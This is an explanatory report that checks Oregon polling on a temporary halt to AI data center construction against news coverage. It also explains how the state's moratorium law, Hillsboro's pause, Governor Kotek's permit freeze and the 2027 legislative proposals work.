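| DHM Research, Oregon, July | Support or oppose a temporary halt | 66% | 25% |
| Milltown Partners in Axios, national, June | Support, oppose or neither, for a temporary ban | 49% | 16% |
| Napolitan News Service, national, May | A candidate who would ban or one who would build, with a reason for each | 41% | 42% |
| ARI, national, July | A moratorium or clear rules | 23% | 57% |

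The wording doesn't account for all of the spread, because Oregon may differ from the country as a whole and opinion was changing between May and July. Milltown's middle option drew people from both sides, but supporters still outnumbered opponents by about three to one, a ratio close to DHM's.

The wording of ARI's question favored the rules over the moratorium. ARI described the rules as providing transparency, community input, money for public benefits and protection from higher electric bills, while letting "responsible" data centers go ahead. It described the moratorium as halting "all" new data centers, without saying it would be temporary. ARI published the result in *Data Center National Polling* (2026) under the heading "Voters choose guardrails over moratoriums" and shortened the wording of both options.

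ARI's result and DHM's can both be right. Someone can support a temporary halt when a pollster asks only about that, yet prefer strict rules when offered both. In its published questions, DHM asked whether Oregonians would accept a halt but not whether it was their first choice.

### Checking the press reports against the toplines

VanderHart's August story for Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) reported both of the main results correctly. Several other news reports got at least one wrong, and readers could have found each mistake by checking DHM's toplines.

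Willamette Week's *New Polling Shows Most Oregonians Wary of AI and Data Centers* reported that 58% of respondents "support a temporary halt on new data center construction and oppose tax breaks." In the toplines, 66% supported the halt (question 37), while 58% called it a Democratic position (question 27). Both questions describe the policy in identical words, so the newspaper may have copied the figure from the wrong one. The figure could also have come from the question on teaching AI in schools, where the result was also 58%.

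The sentence's second problem is that it gives one number for two opinions. Taken literally, it means that 58% of voters held both views. That could be true, since 66% supported the halt and 73% opposed tax breaks, which puts the share holding both views between 39% and 66%. But DHM didn't publish that share. When one percentage is attached to two separate questions, it helps to look for the two original results.

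Axios reported that 67% supported the halt and 77% opposed tax breaks, but those are the results for non-affiliated voters and members of minor parties, 264 of the 600 respondents. Both numbers appear in the last column of the crosstabs page that shows party, and someone at Axios most likely read that column instead of the one headed "Total." The error on the halt was only one point, well within the margin of error, so comparing Axios with another news report might not have raised suspicion. The toplines have no columns for subgroups, so this mistake can't happen there.

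The worst error appeared in September, in an OPB story that other stations also ran. *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium*, the version published by KLCC, a public radio station in Eugene, put support for a moratorium at 36%, probably a typo for 66%. A careful reader could have caught the error from the story alone, because the same sentence cited the figure as evidence of "extreme skepticism" toward data centers. Support of only 36% would be weak evidence of that, and a weak reason for a governor seeking reelection to endorse a moratorium.

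Later polling also made the 36% implausible. In October, KLCC reported that nearly two thirds of likely voters in a new DHM survey for OPB favored a temporary ban. If the number reported in September had been right, support would have jumped by almost 30 points since July. The Journalist's Resource advises reporters to check the questions when a poll shows such a sudden change, because public opinion seldom moves so fast, but in this case the reported number needed checking.

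In December the Portland newspaper Street Roots reported the correct percentages but misdescribed the questions. Brannan (2026), in *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co*, wrote that 66% of Oregonians "wanted cities to ban" data center construction. DHM had asked about a temporary halt and had not mentioned cities. The same story said that 71% "opposed" data centers, but DHM had asked only whether people's impressions were positive or negative. More people disliked data centers than supported even a temporary halt, so a negative impression is not the same as opposition. Brannan also called the findings consistent across parties. Majorities in both major parties supported the halt, but by VanderHart's figures support was 77% among Democrats and 51% among Republicans.

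These errors are harder to spot than a wrong number because comparing percentages won't reveal them. The reader has to check whether the news story matches the question on who would act, what they would do, and for how long.

Some of the loose wording began with DHM, whose write-up left out the "AI" that was in the question and said that Oregonians support "a temporary halt on new data center construction." Willamette Week repeated the phrase almost exactly. VanderHart added AI to a different result, reporting that 71% had negative feelings about data centers that power big companies' AI ambitions, although the questionnaire item was just "Data centers."

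## How party, age, sex and views of AI divide the answers

In every group by party, sex, age, income and region, more of DHM's respondents supported the halt than opposed it, and more opposed the tax breaks than supported them. But the size of the lead varied a lot. Support for the halt was 77% among Democrats and 51% among Republicans, and it was 14 points higher among women than among men. These figures come from groups of 100 to 300 people, so they have a much larger margin of error than the 66% support in the whole sample.

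### How to read a crosstab

Here are the party columns for question 37, on the halt, in a simplified form of the layout that DHM Research uses in its crosstabs:

| Answer | Total | Democrats (N) | Republicans (O) | Non-affiliated and other (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 600 | 192 | 144 | 264 |
| Support | 66% | 77% OP | 51% | 67% O |
| Oppose | 25% | 17% | 39% NP | 23% |
| Don't know | 9% | 6% | 10% | 10% |

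The percentages are calculated within each column, so 77% is the share of Democrats who supported the halt, not the share of supporters who were Democrats. Democrats made up 37% of supporters (148 of 397).

Democratic support has the letters O and P, so it was higher than support among both Republicans and non-affiliated voters by more than chance would easily explain. Republican support has no letter because it wasn't higher than any other group's. To check whether a low figure differs by that much, readers have to look for its column's letter beside the higher figures.

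DHM compared only columns that describe the same characteristic, so it tested Democrats against Republicans but not against women. It also reused the letters, with B meaning the Portland area on one page and liberals on the next. A missing letter doesn't show that two groups agree, because a real difference of several points can easily go undetected in groups this small.

DHM tests differences between groups at the 5% level, so if two groups of voters held identical views, chance would still produce a flagged difference between their samples about 5% of the time. In its guide to the tables, DHM makes the common mistake of saying that a flagged difference is meaningful 95% of the time. The share of flagged differences that are real also depends on how many of the groups compared really differ.

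DHM made 37 comparisons of total support for the halt and flagged 19 of them. If no groups had differed, it would have flagged about two by chance. Many of the comparisons overlap, since most liberals in the sample are Democrats, for example, but chance can't plausibly account for 19.

### Results by group

The margins of error in this table come from the standard formula, assume a result near 50%, and don't account for weighting. With a design effect of 1.3, each would be about 14% wider.

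| Group | Respondents | Margin | Halt: support / oppose | Tax breaks: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 192 | ±7 | 77% / 17% | 13% / 84% |
| Non-affiliated and other | 264 | ±6 | 67% / 23% | 18% / 77% |
| Republicans | 144 | ±8 | 51% / 39% | 35% / 54% |
| Women | 302 | ±6 | 73% / 16% | 13% / 79% |
| Men | 290 | ±6 | 59% / 35% | 29% / 67% |
| Aged 18–29 | 103 | ±10 | 76% / 16% | 9% / 84% |
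| Aged 30–44 | 153 | ±8 | 72% / 22% | 16% / 78% |
| Aged 45–64 | 176 | ±7 | 57% / 30% | 26% / 68% |
| Aged 65 or over | 167 | ±8 | 64% / 27% | 26% / 68% |
| High school or less | 198 | ±7 | 73% / 21% | 18% / 76% |
| Some college or two-year degree | 192 | ±7 | 69% / 24% | 25% / 70% |
| Four-year degree or more | 210 | ±7 | 58% / 29% | 19% / 74% |
| Income under $50,000 | 174 | ±7 | 73% / 21% | 20% / 75% |
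| $50,000 to under $100,000 | 174 | ±7 | 71% / 21% | 16% / 79% |
| $100,000 to under $150,000 | 114 | ±9 | 61% / 30% | 25% / 69% |
| $150,000 or more | 138 | ±8 | 55% / 31% | 23% / 68% |
| Portland area | 253 | ±6 | 66% / 25% | 20% / 75% |
| Willamette Valley | 160 | ±8 | 70% / 22% | 20% / 72% |
| Rest of the state | 188 | ±7 | 64% / 27% | 22% / 73% |

Opposition to tax breaks was more uniform across groups than opinion on the halt. It was at least 54% in every group in the table, including 55% among the 60 respondents who called themselves very conservative. Those respondents were close to evenly divided on the halt, at 47% to 41%. None of the 80 respondents who called themselves very liberal supported the tax breaks.

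VanderHart reported that 83% of Democrats opposed the tax breaks, while the crosstabs show 84%. Both figures are defensible. The tables list 160 of 192 Democrats as opposed, which is 83%, but DHM presumably calculated its percentage before rounding those counts.

Some of DHM's groups are too small or too mixed to be much use. Only 8 respondents were non-binary. DHM compared white respondents, 69% of whom supported the halt, with a single group of 156 people of color, 60% of whom did. Of those 156, 61 described their race or ethnicity as "other", 42 were Hispanic, 23 were Asian or Pacific Islander and 10 were Black, so the poll doesn't show what any one of these communities thinks.

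### Whether most Republicans support the halt

VanderHart reported that a majority of Republicans, 51%, "might" back a moratorium, and the hedge was justified. DHM's tables count 73 of the 144 Republicans as supporters, and exactly half would have been 72. For a result of 51% in a group of that size, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 144) = 0.082, or about 8 points

True support among registered Republicans could therefore plausibly be from 43% to 59%. DHM would have needed a margin of error below one point to show that 51% was a majority, which would require surveying about 9,600 Republicans.

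Whether more Republicans supported the halt than opposed it is an easier thing to establish, since 10% had no opinion. Supporters led by 12 points, 51% to 39%. The margin for a lead between two shares *p* and *q* of the same group is:

1.96 × √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.51, *q* = 0.39 and *n* = 144, the margin of error on the 12-point lead is about 15 points. The true result could range from a 3-point lead for opponents to a 27-point lead for supporters. More Republicans probably support the halt than oppose it, but the poll doesn't establish this. A 12-point lead would have exceeded its margin of error in a sample of about 240 Republicans, which would require polling roughly 1,000 voters in all.

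Grouping respondents by ideology rather than party gives slightly firmer evidence about the political right. DHM asked respondents to describe their own views, and 192 called themselves conservative. Only 102 of them were registered Republicans, and most of the others belonged to no party. Conservatives supported the halt by 55% to 35%, a 20-point lead with a margin of error of about 13 points. Conservatives in Oregon therefore probably leaned toward the halt in July, but the poll again doesn't show that a majority of them supported it.

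The same arithmetic gives a clearer result on tax breaks. Republicans opposed them by 54% to 35%, a lead of 19 points with a margin of error of about 15. It's fair to say that more Republicans opposed the tax breaks than supported them, but not that most opposed them.

None of this casts doubt on the gap between the parties. Democratic support for the halt was 26 points higher than Republican support, and the margin of error for that difference was about 10 points.

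### Age, education and the pollster's remark

John Horvick of DHM told VanderHart that there were no "big demographic differences by generation or education or area of the state," at least for now. If he meant answers about the halt, DHM's tables support this for area but not for generation or education.

Support was 19 points higher among voters aged 18 to 29 than among those aged 45 to 64, with a margin of error of about 11 points. It was 15 points higher among voters with a high school education or less than among those with a four-year degree, with a margin of error of about 9 points. DHM's software flagged both gaps, along with an 18-point gap between the lowest and highest income groups.

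Horvick may have had other questions in mind. In VanderHart's story the remark follows the figures on tax breaks, where DHM flagged no differences by education. Opposition to the tax breaks did vary by age, from 84% of the youngest group to 68% of everyone over 44. The remark fits best with people's general impressions of data centers. Between 66% and 78% of each age group had a negative impression, as did between 68% and 72% of people at each level of education, and DHM flagged none of those differences.

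Even on that question, young voters felt more strongly: 62% of those under 30 had a very negative impression of data centers, compared with 39% of those 65 or over. News From The States summarized the poll more accurately than Horvick did when it reported stronger feelings against data centers among women, young people and Democrats.

The data support a divide at around age 45, with younger voters keener on a halt. Support was lowest among those aged 45 to 64, at 57%, and was 64% among those 65 or over, but that 7-point difference could easily be chance. The 12-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups is of borderline significance. It exceeds the 11-point margin given by the simple formula, but DHM's software did not flag it as significant, perhaps because the software allows for weighting.

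Support for the halt was 15 points lower among people with four-year degrees than among those with a high school education or less, but about half of that gap came from graduates being more likely to say they did not know (14% compared with 6%). Opposition among graduates was 29%, only 8 points higher than in the less educated group, and DHM did not flag that difference.

### Whether party explains the other gaps

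Support for the halt was 73% among women and 59% among men. Women in the sample were more likely than men to be Democrats, but by a rough estimate, that accounts for only about 1 point of the 14-point gap. DHM didn't publish results for combined groups such as Republican women, so the estimate assumes that every respondent was as likely to support the halt as the average member of the same party. Given the mix of parties in each sex, support would then have been about 67% among women and 66% among men.

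The same check on age predicts 67% support among voters under 30 and about 65% among those aged 45 to 64, but the actual gap was 19 points. Because Democrats are more common among graduates, the check predicts 68% support among graduates and 65% among non-graduates, but graduates were actually 15 points less supportive.

Party divided the answers more than any other factor in the table, but other factors divided them too. A Democratic politician whose district has many well-paid graduates might hear more doubts about a halt than the 77% support among Democrats suggests.

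Income and education are harder to separate. Of the 138 respondents with household incomes of $150,000 or more, 83 had four-year degrees. By the same method, education would account for about 6 of the 18 points between the lowest and highest income groups. The rest could reflect income itself, since a rise in the electric bill matters less to a rich household, but the published questions did not cover respondents' reasons.

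### What the area figures leave out

DHM flagged no differences by area on the halt, tax breaks or impressions of data centers. The results support Horvick on this, but they compare only three very large areas. "Rest of the state" covers everything outside the three Portland counties and the Willamette Valley, so it combines the counties that have most of Oregon's data centers with others that have none.

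Morrow County, where Amazon has a large presence, has about 12,000 residents, according to KLCC. Even if all of them were voters, a sample of 600 from the state's 3.06 million voters would include only two or three of them, so the poll can't show whether people who live among data centers, and whose neighbors work in them, want a halt.

Other evidence from the area is mixed. News From The States reported that Oregon Rural Action, a local group, announced on July 31 that it would pursue a moratorium on data center expansion in Morrow and Umatilla counties. Umatilla County Commissioner Dan Dorran told KLCC that he did not know on what grounds the county would ban data centers. Neither statement is much evidence of how ordinary voters there would answer.

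### The link with views of AI

The widest gap was between people who liked AI and people who did not. The crosstabs combine the answers about AI with the answers about chatbots.

| Impression of AI or chatbots | Respondents | Halt: support / oppose | Tax breaks: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 362 | 81% / 13% | 8% / 88% |
| Positive | 196 | 40% / 49% | 41% / 51% |
| Don't know | 42 | 57% / 21% | 34% / 46% |

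The 41-point gap in support for the halt has a margin of error of about 8 points, so sampling error can't explain it. People with a positive impression of AI were the only sizable group in the crosstabs where opponents of the halt outnumbered supporters. Opponents led by 9 points, which is within the 13-point margin of error, so the group may have been evenly split. It still tended to oppose tax breaks.

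People with positive and negative impressions of AI gave similar support to three of the five restrictive policies: telling customers about chatbots (91% and 95%), safety tests (88% and 92%) and age checks (90% and 84%). They differed more on banning AI-generated images in campaign advertising (74% and 89%), and they clearly differed on the halt. DHM Research's statement in its write-up that people who like AI "want the same restrictions as everyone else" is therefore true of only three of the five policies, and the write-up itself reports the difference on the halt two paragraphs later.

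Disliking AI may make people want to stop data centers, but the poll can't show this, because the same numbers would appear if the influence ran the other way. For example, someone who blames a local data center for higher electric bills may come to dislike AI.

A third factor could also produce both opinions. Political ideology explains only a small part of the 41-point gap. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to have a negative impression of AI or chatbots (77% compared with 53%), and more likely to support the halt. But if support had depended only on whether people were liberal, moderate or conservative, it would have been about 68% among people with a negative impression of AI and 64% among those with a positive one. Distrust of big technology companies might explain more of the gap, but DHM's published questions did not measure it.

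The two questions may also partly measure the same thing. The halt question mentions *AI* data centers, so respondents with no particular view on the buildings could have answered based on their view of AI. DHM also asked for impressions of AI earlier in the same interview, so some people may have tried to keep their answers consistent.

Separating these possibilities would take an experiment. A pollster could give a random half of the sample favorable information about AI that doesn't mention data centers, then ask everyone about the halt. If the halves gave different answers, the information would be the likely cause. A pollster could also interview the same people twice, months apart, to see which opinion changed first, but that would be weaker evidence.

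### Which party voters thought wanted each policy

DHM's write-up also claims that voters "tend to think only their political party shares their views." The next table has the figures to check this. In each of the last two columns, the first figure is the share of that party's voters who thought Democrats were more likely to take the position, and the second is the share who thought Republicans were. The rest did not know.

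| Policy | Support: Democrats / Republicans | Democrats' answers: Democratic / Republican | Republicans' answers: Democratic / Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell customers about chatbots | 95% / 93% | 80% / 4% | 14% / 59% |
| Check ages for chatbots | 87% / 90% | 62% / 14% | 10% / 62% |
| Ban AI images in campaign ads | 89% / 74% | 74% / 4% | 18% / 42% |
| Safety tests for powerful models | 92% / 87% | 77% / 8% | 21% / 55% |
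| Temporary halt on AI data centers | 77% / 51% | 74% / 6% | 43% / 30% |
| Tax breaks for AI data centers | 13% / 35% | 9% / 73% | 28% / 48% |

Age checks fit DHM's description best. About nine in ten voters in each party supported them, and 62% in each party thought their own party was more likely to propose them. The other three policies unrelated to data centers fit it less well. On campaign images, DHM points out that only 18% of Republicans saw the ban as a Democratic position, but doesn't mention that only 42% saw it as a Republican one and 40% did not know.

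The halt is an exception to this pattern, because 43% of Republicans called it a Democratic position and only 30% called it a Republican one, whereas they tended to see age checks as Republican. That 13-point gap is just inside its margin of error of 14 points, so Republicans may have been evenly divided on the halt.

Tax breaks are a second exception. Republicans tended to oppose them but assigned them to their own party by 48% to 28%, a gap that chance would not easily explain. So on both data center policies, many Republicans seem to have disagreed with what they thought was their party's position. This can't be confirmed, because DHM did not publish how the Republicans who called the halt Democratic felt about it themselves. Most of them may have opposed it, and the Republicans who supported it may have been the ones who thought their party agreed.

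The word "only" in DHM's claim is also too strong. DHM Research asked which party was *more likely* to take each position and did not offer "both" as an answer. A Democrat who believed nearly every politician favored age checks still had to pick a party or say "don't know." Among Democrats, 62% picked their own party, but 26 of those 62 points came from people who said it was just "somewhat" more likely.

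In DHM's topline results, voters saw keeping state AI rules minimal as the most partisan policy, with 63% of the whole sample calling it a Republican position and 13% a Democratic one. DHM's write-up instead says voters "most clearly read as partisan" the tax breaks, because 59% called them Republican, but 18% called them Democratic, so the gap was smaller. The halt was seen as just as partisan as tax breaks in the other direction, with 58% calling it Democratic and 17% Republican.

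These perceptions could change faster than people's own opinions, since a quarter of voters in July didn't know which party was more likely to want a halt. By October, according to KLCC, both major candidates for governor supported a moratorium, so a Republican voter asked again that month would have had much better reason to call it a Republican position.

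## What a temporary halt would mean in Oregon

When DHM asked voters about "a temporary halt," Oregon had almost no examples of one. By mid-October, several city councils and the governor had imposed different kinds of pauses, and a group of lawmakers had proposed a much longer one. The table shows the status of the main versions in early December 2026.

| Form | Who acts, and under what power | Length | What it leaves alone | Position |
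|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillsboro's moratorium | City council, under the state law on local moratoriums | 120 days from July 27, with a possible extension of up to six months | Projects that had already applied | First term ended November 24; extension vote scheduled for November 17 |
| State-land order | Governor, by directing state agencies | September 8, 2026 to July 1, 2027 | Private land and requests already approved | In force |
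| Permit freeze | Governor, by directing the environmental regulator | October 9, 2026 to July 1, 2027 | Running data centers and projects that need no new permit | In force, but under challenge in court |
| Three-year moratorium | Legislature, by passing a law | Three years | Smaller data centers | Proposed for the session that starts on January 19, 2027 |

The three pauses imposed so far cover all data centers, not only those for AI. None of them stops work on a building that already has its approvals.

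### What state law requires of a local moratorium

*Oregon Revised Statutes* 197.505 to 197.540 set conditions for any local moratorium on construction. A city therefore can't stop taking applications from an industry just because its residents dislike it. The rules apply to cities, counties and special districts, which run local services such as water or sewers. Before adopting a moratorium, a local government must notify the state's land-use agency at least 45 days before the final public hearing, write findings that justify the pause, and hold the hearing.

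The findings must show either a coming shortage of public facilities or a "compelling need." To justify a pause by a shortage, the council must estimate how far demand would exceed capacity and limit the pause to the places where that would happen. It then has 60 days to adopt a plan to fix the shortage. The pause can last six months from the date of the plan, and the council can extend it three times by up to six months each, so a pause on this ground can last about 26 months at most.

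Compelling need is harder to show. The council has to find that existing rules can't prevent "irrevocable public harm," that the alternatives are unsatisfactory, and that the harm outweighs the moratorium's effects on neighboring communities. It also has to have the staff and money to finish new rules before the moratorium ends. In cities and on land set aside for their growth, this kind of moratorium can last at most 120 days. After another hearing, the council can extend it by up to six months if it finds that the problem persists and that the council is making reasonable progress on it.

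A county can also claim compelling need on rural land. The 120-day limit doesn't apply there, but the county must have a work plan and a schedule.

Opponents of a local moratorium have to take their case to the Land Use Board of Appeals, a state body that hears planning disputes, because the law bars circuit courts from reviewing moratoriums. The board can cancel a moratorium that breaks these rules. It can also rule that a policy is a moratorium even if the council calls it something else. It did so in a 1999 case listed in the State of Oregon's digest of the board's rulings, after the city of Stayton refused to consider requests to join the city until it had updated its list of buildable land.

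No city could impose a three-year halt on its own under this law, no matter how many of its voters wanted one.

### Hillsboro

Hillsboro's pause lasts 120 days, the limit for a compelling-need moratorium. According to the City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026), the city stopped accepting land-use applications for new or expanded data centers and for large battery storage sites. The pause covers a data center only when it is a "primary use," meaning it takes up more than 20% of a site's floor space, construction value or electrical capacity, or more than 20 megawatts of power.

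Developers who applied before July 27 can keep going. The council gave only a day's notice of its meeting because of that exemption. Mike Rogoway, a business reporter at The Oregonian, said in KLCC's *Just say no to data centers* (2026) that councilors feared companies would file a batch of applications if they heard about the plan in advance. He said data centers already take up about 440 acres in Hillsboro.

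Hillsboro gave one day's notice of the meeting, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to give the state 45 days' notice. The city would have had to write to the land-use agency by June 12, and its announcement doesn't mention such a letter. A letter could have let a watchful developer learn of the plan six weeks early, but without one the moratorium was open to challenge.

Hillsboro has used its pause to rewrite its development code. In October the council adopted rules on where data centers may go and how the city approves them, according to NewsBreak's *Hillsboro may extend pause on new data centers* (2026). The city has scheduled design rules for winter and spring 2027 because it wants studies that would help the rules survive a lawsuit, according to City of Hillsboro's *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro*.

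The first term was therefore too short to finish the work. The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026) reported that the council would vote on November 17 on an extension of up to six months, which could carry the pause to late May 2027. Without an extension, developers could apply again from November 24, subject to the October rules. State law caps each extension at six months but doesn't clearly limit the number of extensions for a moratorium of this kind, although NewsBreak described six months as the most the law allows.

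### Salem and other cities

A planned data center can lose part of its site when a city moves more slowly, as happened in Salem. The Bond Buyer's *Oregon governor puts the kibosh on plans for Salem data center* reports that Verrus, a California company funded by Google, planned to build at the Mill Creek Corporate Center on a site that included 32 acres of state land. The city negotiated under a non-disclosure agreement until a July 27 council meeting, when the $5 billion plan became public and dozens of residents protested. Three days later, Governor Kotek canceled the land sale.

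Verrus then submitted plans for a data center on private land, just before the council met on August 3 to consider a moratorium. The council voted unanimously to move toward one, but Stapilus (2026) pointed out in *Will data centers be Oregon's big political issue this fall?* that the vote came too late to stop Verrus. Under the 45-day rule, the council could not have held its final hearing until mid-September, even if it had notified the state the next day. That delay gives developers time to apply before a moratorium begins, which is what Hillsboro was trying to prevent.

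Other places made different choices:

- **Woodburn** passed a moratorium in September because officials doubted that the city could supply enough water, according to OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026). That reasoning fits the public-facilities ground better than compelling need.
- **Hood River** planned a pause through the end of 2026, although it had no commercial or industrial parcel big enough for a standard data center. One councilor who voted to have it drafted called it "a solution looking for a problem," as Gorge Radio's *HR Council Moves Toward Moratorium On Data Center Development* reported. The city renewed the pause in November, according to Walker, in *Data center pause renewed*.
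- **Washington County**, which surrounds Hillsboro, declined to adopt a moratorium at the start of September, as reported by Megaw (2026), in *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*.

A local halt can thus leave land open just beyond the city limits, or cover a city where nobody could have built anyway.

### Morrow and Umatilla counties

In eastern Oregon, the push for a local halt has come from a nonprofit, Oregon Rural Action, which said in July that it would pursue a moratorium in Morrow and Umatilla counties. Under the state law, a county commission or city council would need to adopt one.

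The statute offers some grounds for a local ban, though Jefferson Public Radio reported that Umatilla County Commissioner Dan Dorran doubted there were any. A shortage of water or sewer capacity would be one such ground, and on rural land a finding of irrevocable harm could support a pause without the 120-day limit. But the commissioners would have to want a pause, and Umatilla County has instead gone to court to get data center permits moving again.

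Oregon Rural Action has also questioned how independent the local governments are. Through public records requests, it found that Umatilla County, the City of Umatilla and seven other local governments in the two counties had signed non-disclosure agreements with Amazon, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek's data center pause* (2026). Such agreements are common in economic development, and signing one doesn't prove that an official is acting on Amazon's behalf. But they make it harder for residents to get information about water use or wastewater, which they would need as evidence for a local moratorium.

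### The governor's two orders

Kotek came to a statewide pause in stages. On August 7 her office announced that she supported local moratoriums but said the state lacked authority to enact a statewide one. A month later she started with land the state controls. Her office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land* lists what agencies had to stop approving for data center projects: easements, rights-of-way, leases, rentals, land-use permits, and sales or transfers of state property. The pause runs through July 1, 2027, unless the governor or the Legislature acts sooner.

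Most data centers are on private land, so the order was unlikely to stop many of them. Local officials told Sierra that they did not expect it to slow expansion in eastern Oregon. However, *Oregon Governor's New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects* (D'Attaray, 2026) reports that Oregon's transportation department paused 20 applications for fiber-optic lines because of the order.

The second order was much broader. In an October 9 letter to Leah Feldon, director of the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), Kotek told the agency to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July. Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* reported that most large data centers could not be built without those permits, whether on public or private land.

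The freeze applies to private land because DEQ regulates pollution wherever it occurs. A large data center has backup diesel generators that pollute the air, and it may also discharge used cooling water. An owner who has the land and the county's approval still needs the state's permission for the generators and any discharge. Kotek also told DEQ to stop processing requests from cities and counties to change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. Otherwise, a data center could get around the freeze by sending its water to a city's treatment plant.

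During a halt, any of Amazon's ten projects in Morrow County that still lack a state permit would have to wait, even though the county has approved them.

A small data center that needs no new pollution permit can still go ahead. DEQ also continues some work on the large ones. Agency spokesperson Antony Sparrow told OPB that staff work on a draft permit until it reaches the public comment stage, then stop. If the freeze ends on schedule, some applications may be well advanced, and the real delay could be shorter than the nine months between October and July.

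### The court challenge

The City of Umatilla declared an emergency over the freeze on October 20. On November 11, the city and Umatilla County asked a circuit court judge to order DEQ to resume processing permits.

According to OPB, their lawyers argue that Kotek did not amend, suspend or repeal any DEQ rule. They say DEQ must therefore judge each application on its merits and cannot set aside a whole class of them because the governor told it to. The state's best answer is probably that a short delay is not a refusal, and that a governor may direct the work of an agency she oversees. DEQ declined to comment on the petition.

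Kotek's August announcement could be awkward for the state. She had said that Oregon had no power to enact a statewide moratorium, but two months later she imposed a permit freeze with much the same effect. *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026), in The Corvallis Advocate, makes this point in its title. However, a freeze on permits is legally different from a ban on building, and a judge could accept one without the other.

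The law on local moratoriums gives the petitioners little help. It requires hearings and written findings from cities, counties and special districts, but not from the governor or state agencies. An earlier bill in the Oregon Legislature would have added state agencies, but the current statute does not include them. Kotek could therefore pause projects statewide with a letter, without the notice, findings and hearing that Hillsboro needed to pause them within the city.

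The case was still open in early December. The freeze expires on July 1, so a slow court could leave the question of the governor's power unanswered.

### What the Legislature might pass in 2027

Only the Legislature could clearly impose a halt of several years. Four Democrats plan to propose a three-year halt for large data centers: Senators Jeff Golden and Courtney Neron Misslin, and Representatives Lesly Muñoz and Farrah Chaichi. The Oregon Working Families Party, the Democratic Socialists of America, several conservation groups and some farm owners support them, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Golden said the mood had changed quickly, recalling that a mild proposal on data center tax breaks "was treated as radical six months ago."

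The Portland Focal's *Oregon Lawmakers Race to Regulate Data Centers* (2026) reported at the end of November that the proposal for a three-year halt appeared to have little support, even though more than a dozen legislators had drafted or backed other plans to regulate the industry. Those plans include bans on non-disclosure agreements, public reporting of power and water use, and limits on diesel generators.

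Kotek's position has become less clear. At a rally on September 8, she called on the Legislature to pass a statewide moratorium in 2027, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek pauses all consideration of state land for data centers* (2026). After her reelection in November, she instead said lawmakers needed to pass a bill on "data center oversight and standards" in the first 60 days of the session, or by about March 20, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'I'm back to work'*. She has promised her own bill on water, energy and transparency but had not released details by late November.

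These goals are compatible if the permit freeze is meant to delay projects while lawmakers write the standards. Once the standards are law, continuing the freeze would need a different justification.

Kotek was also waiting for advice. Her Data Center Advisory Committee had planned to issue its recommendations before the election, then moved the deadline to the end of the year. The committee's chair, Margaret Hoffman, presented them to legislators on December 3. The list in Baumhardt, in *Oregon Governor's Advisers Recommend More Regulations, Smaller Tax Breaks For Data Centers*, includes:

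- an end to non-disclosure agreements between local governments and data center companies
- a ban on building data centers on the two most valuable classes of farmland
- a distance of at least 1,500 feet from neighborhoods, schools and churches
- 100% clean energy, with no diesel generators after 2029
- fees to help modernize the electrical grid

The recommendations would allow more data centers on stricter terms and do not include a moratorium. This approach resembles the "clear rules" that most voters in ARI's national poll preferred to a moratorium.

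### New York's order and its unsigned bill

Jefferson Public Radio reported in August that New York had passed a one-year moratorium on data centers using 20 megawatts or more, but the bill was not yet law. The legislature approved it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it by November 23, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She has until the end of the year to decide.

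The pause in force is Hochul's own Executive Order 62, issued on July 14. Its threshold is 50 megawatts, so it does not cover some data centers that the bill would stop. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises developers, explains how it works in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The state's environmental agency withholds certain permits for large data centers while another agency studies their effects on power, water, air and noise. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. Local permits are unaffected, so a project that needs no state permit can continue.

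The order has no fixed end date, though Hochul calls it a one-year pause. It lasts until the agency finishes the study, which has no deadline.

Kotek's permit freeze closely resembles Hochul's in New York. Both governors used environmental permits to act faster than a legislature would have, and both face doubts about their authority to do so. Oregon's freeze has a firm end date and no size threshold, while New York's has a size threshold but could last longer than its advertised year.

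Julie Samuels, who heads the trade group Tech:NYC, preferred Gov. Hochul's order to the New York bill and called the governor's approach "pretty moderate," according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Companies that oppose moratoriums in general may still accept a mild one if it makes a stricter one less likely.

### The arguments for and against a pause

The main argument for a pause is that it gives officials time to write rules before more projects go ahead. Kotek told DEQ that she wanted to study the advisory committee's recommendations and leave time for the 2027 legislative session. A data center lasts decades, and one approved under the old rules may be exempt from the new ones. Developers also have a reason to hurry once they know stricter rules are coming, as Verrus did in Salem.

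Opponents reply that governments could have written the rules earlier. Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, asked in a debate what she had been doing for the last four years. The same complaint applies to Oregon, which had 123 data centers before its governor appointed a committee to study them. But delay by past governors and legislatures doesn't make it wiser to approve the next project under rules that officials already consider inadequate.

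This argument supports a pause only for as long as the work takes. Hillsboro needed more than 120 days, and the state expects to need until the summer of 2027. A three-year pause is harder to justify, because the committee produced detailed recommendations in under a year. Tammy Carpenter, who campaigned on a three-year pause and won her race for the Oregon House, says the state needs that long to work out how to manage the effects of data centers.

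Opponents of a pause point to lost jobs and investment. Amazon executive Shannon Kellogg said Oregon could lose thousands of jobs and billions of dollars because of the permit freeze. The City of Umatilla's estimates included at least 1,000 construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones, according to TechRadar's *Oregon city declares 'state of emergency' after statewide ban*.

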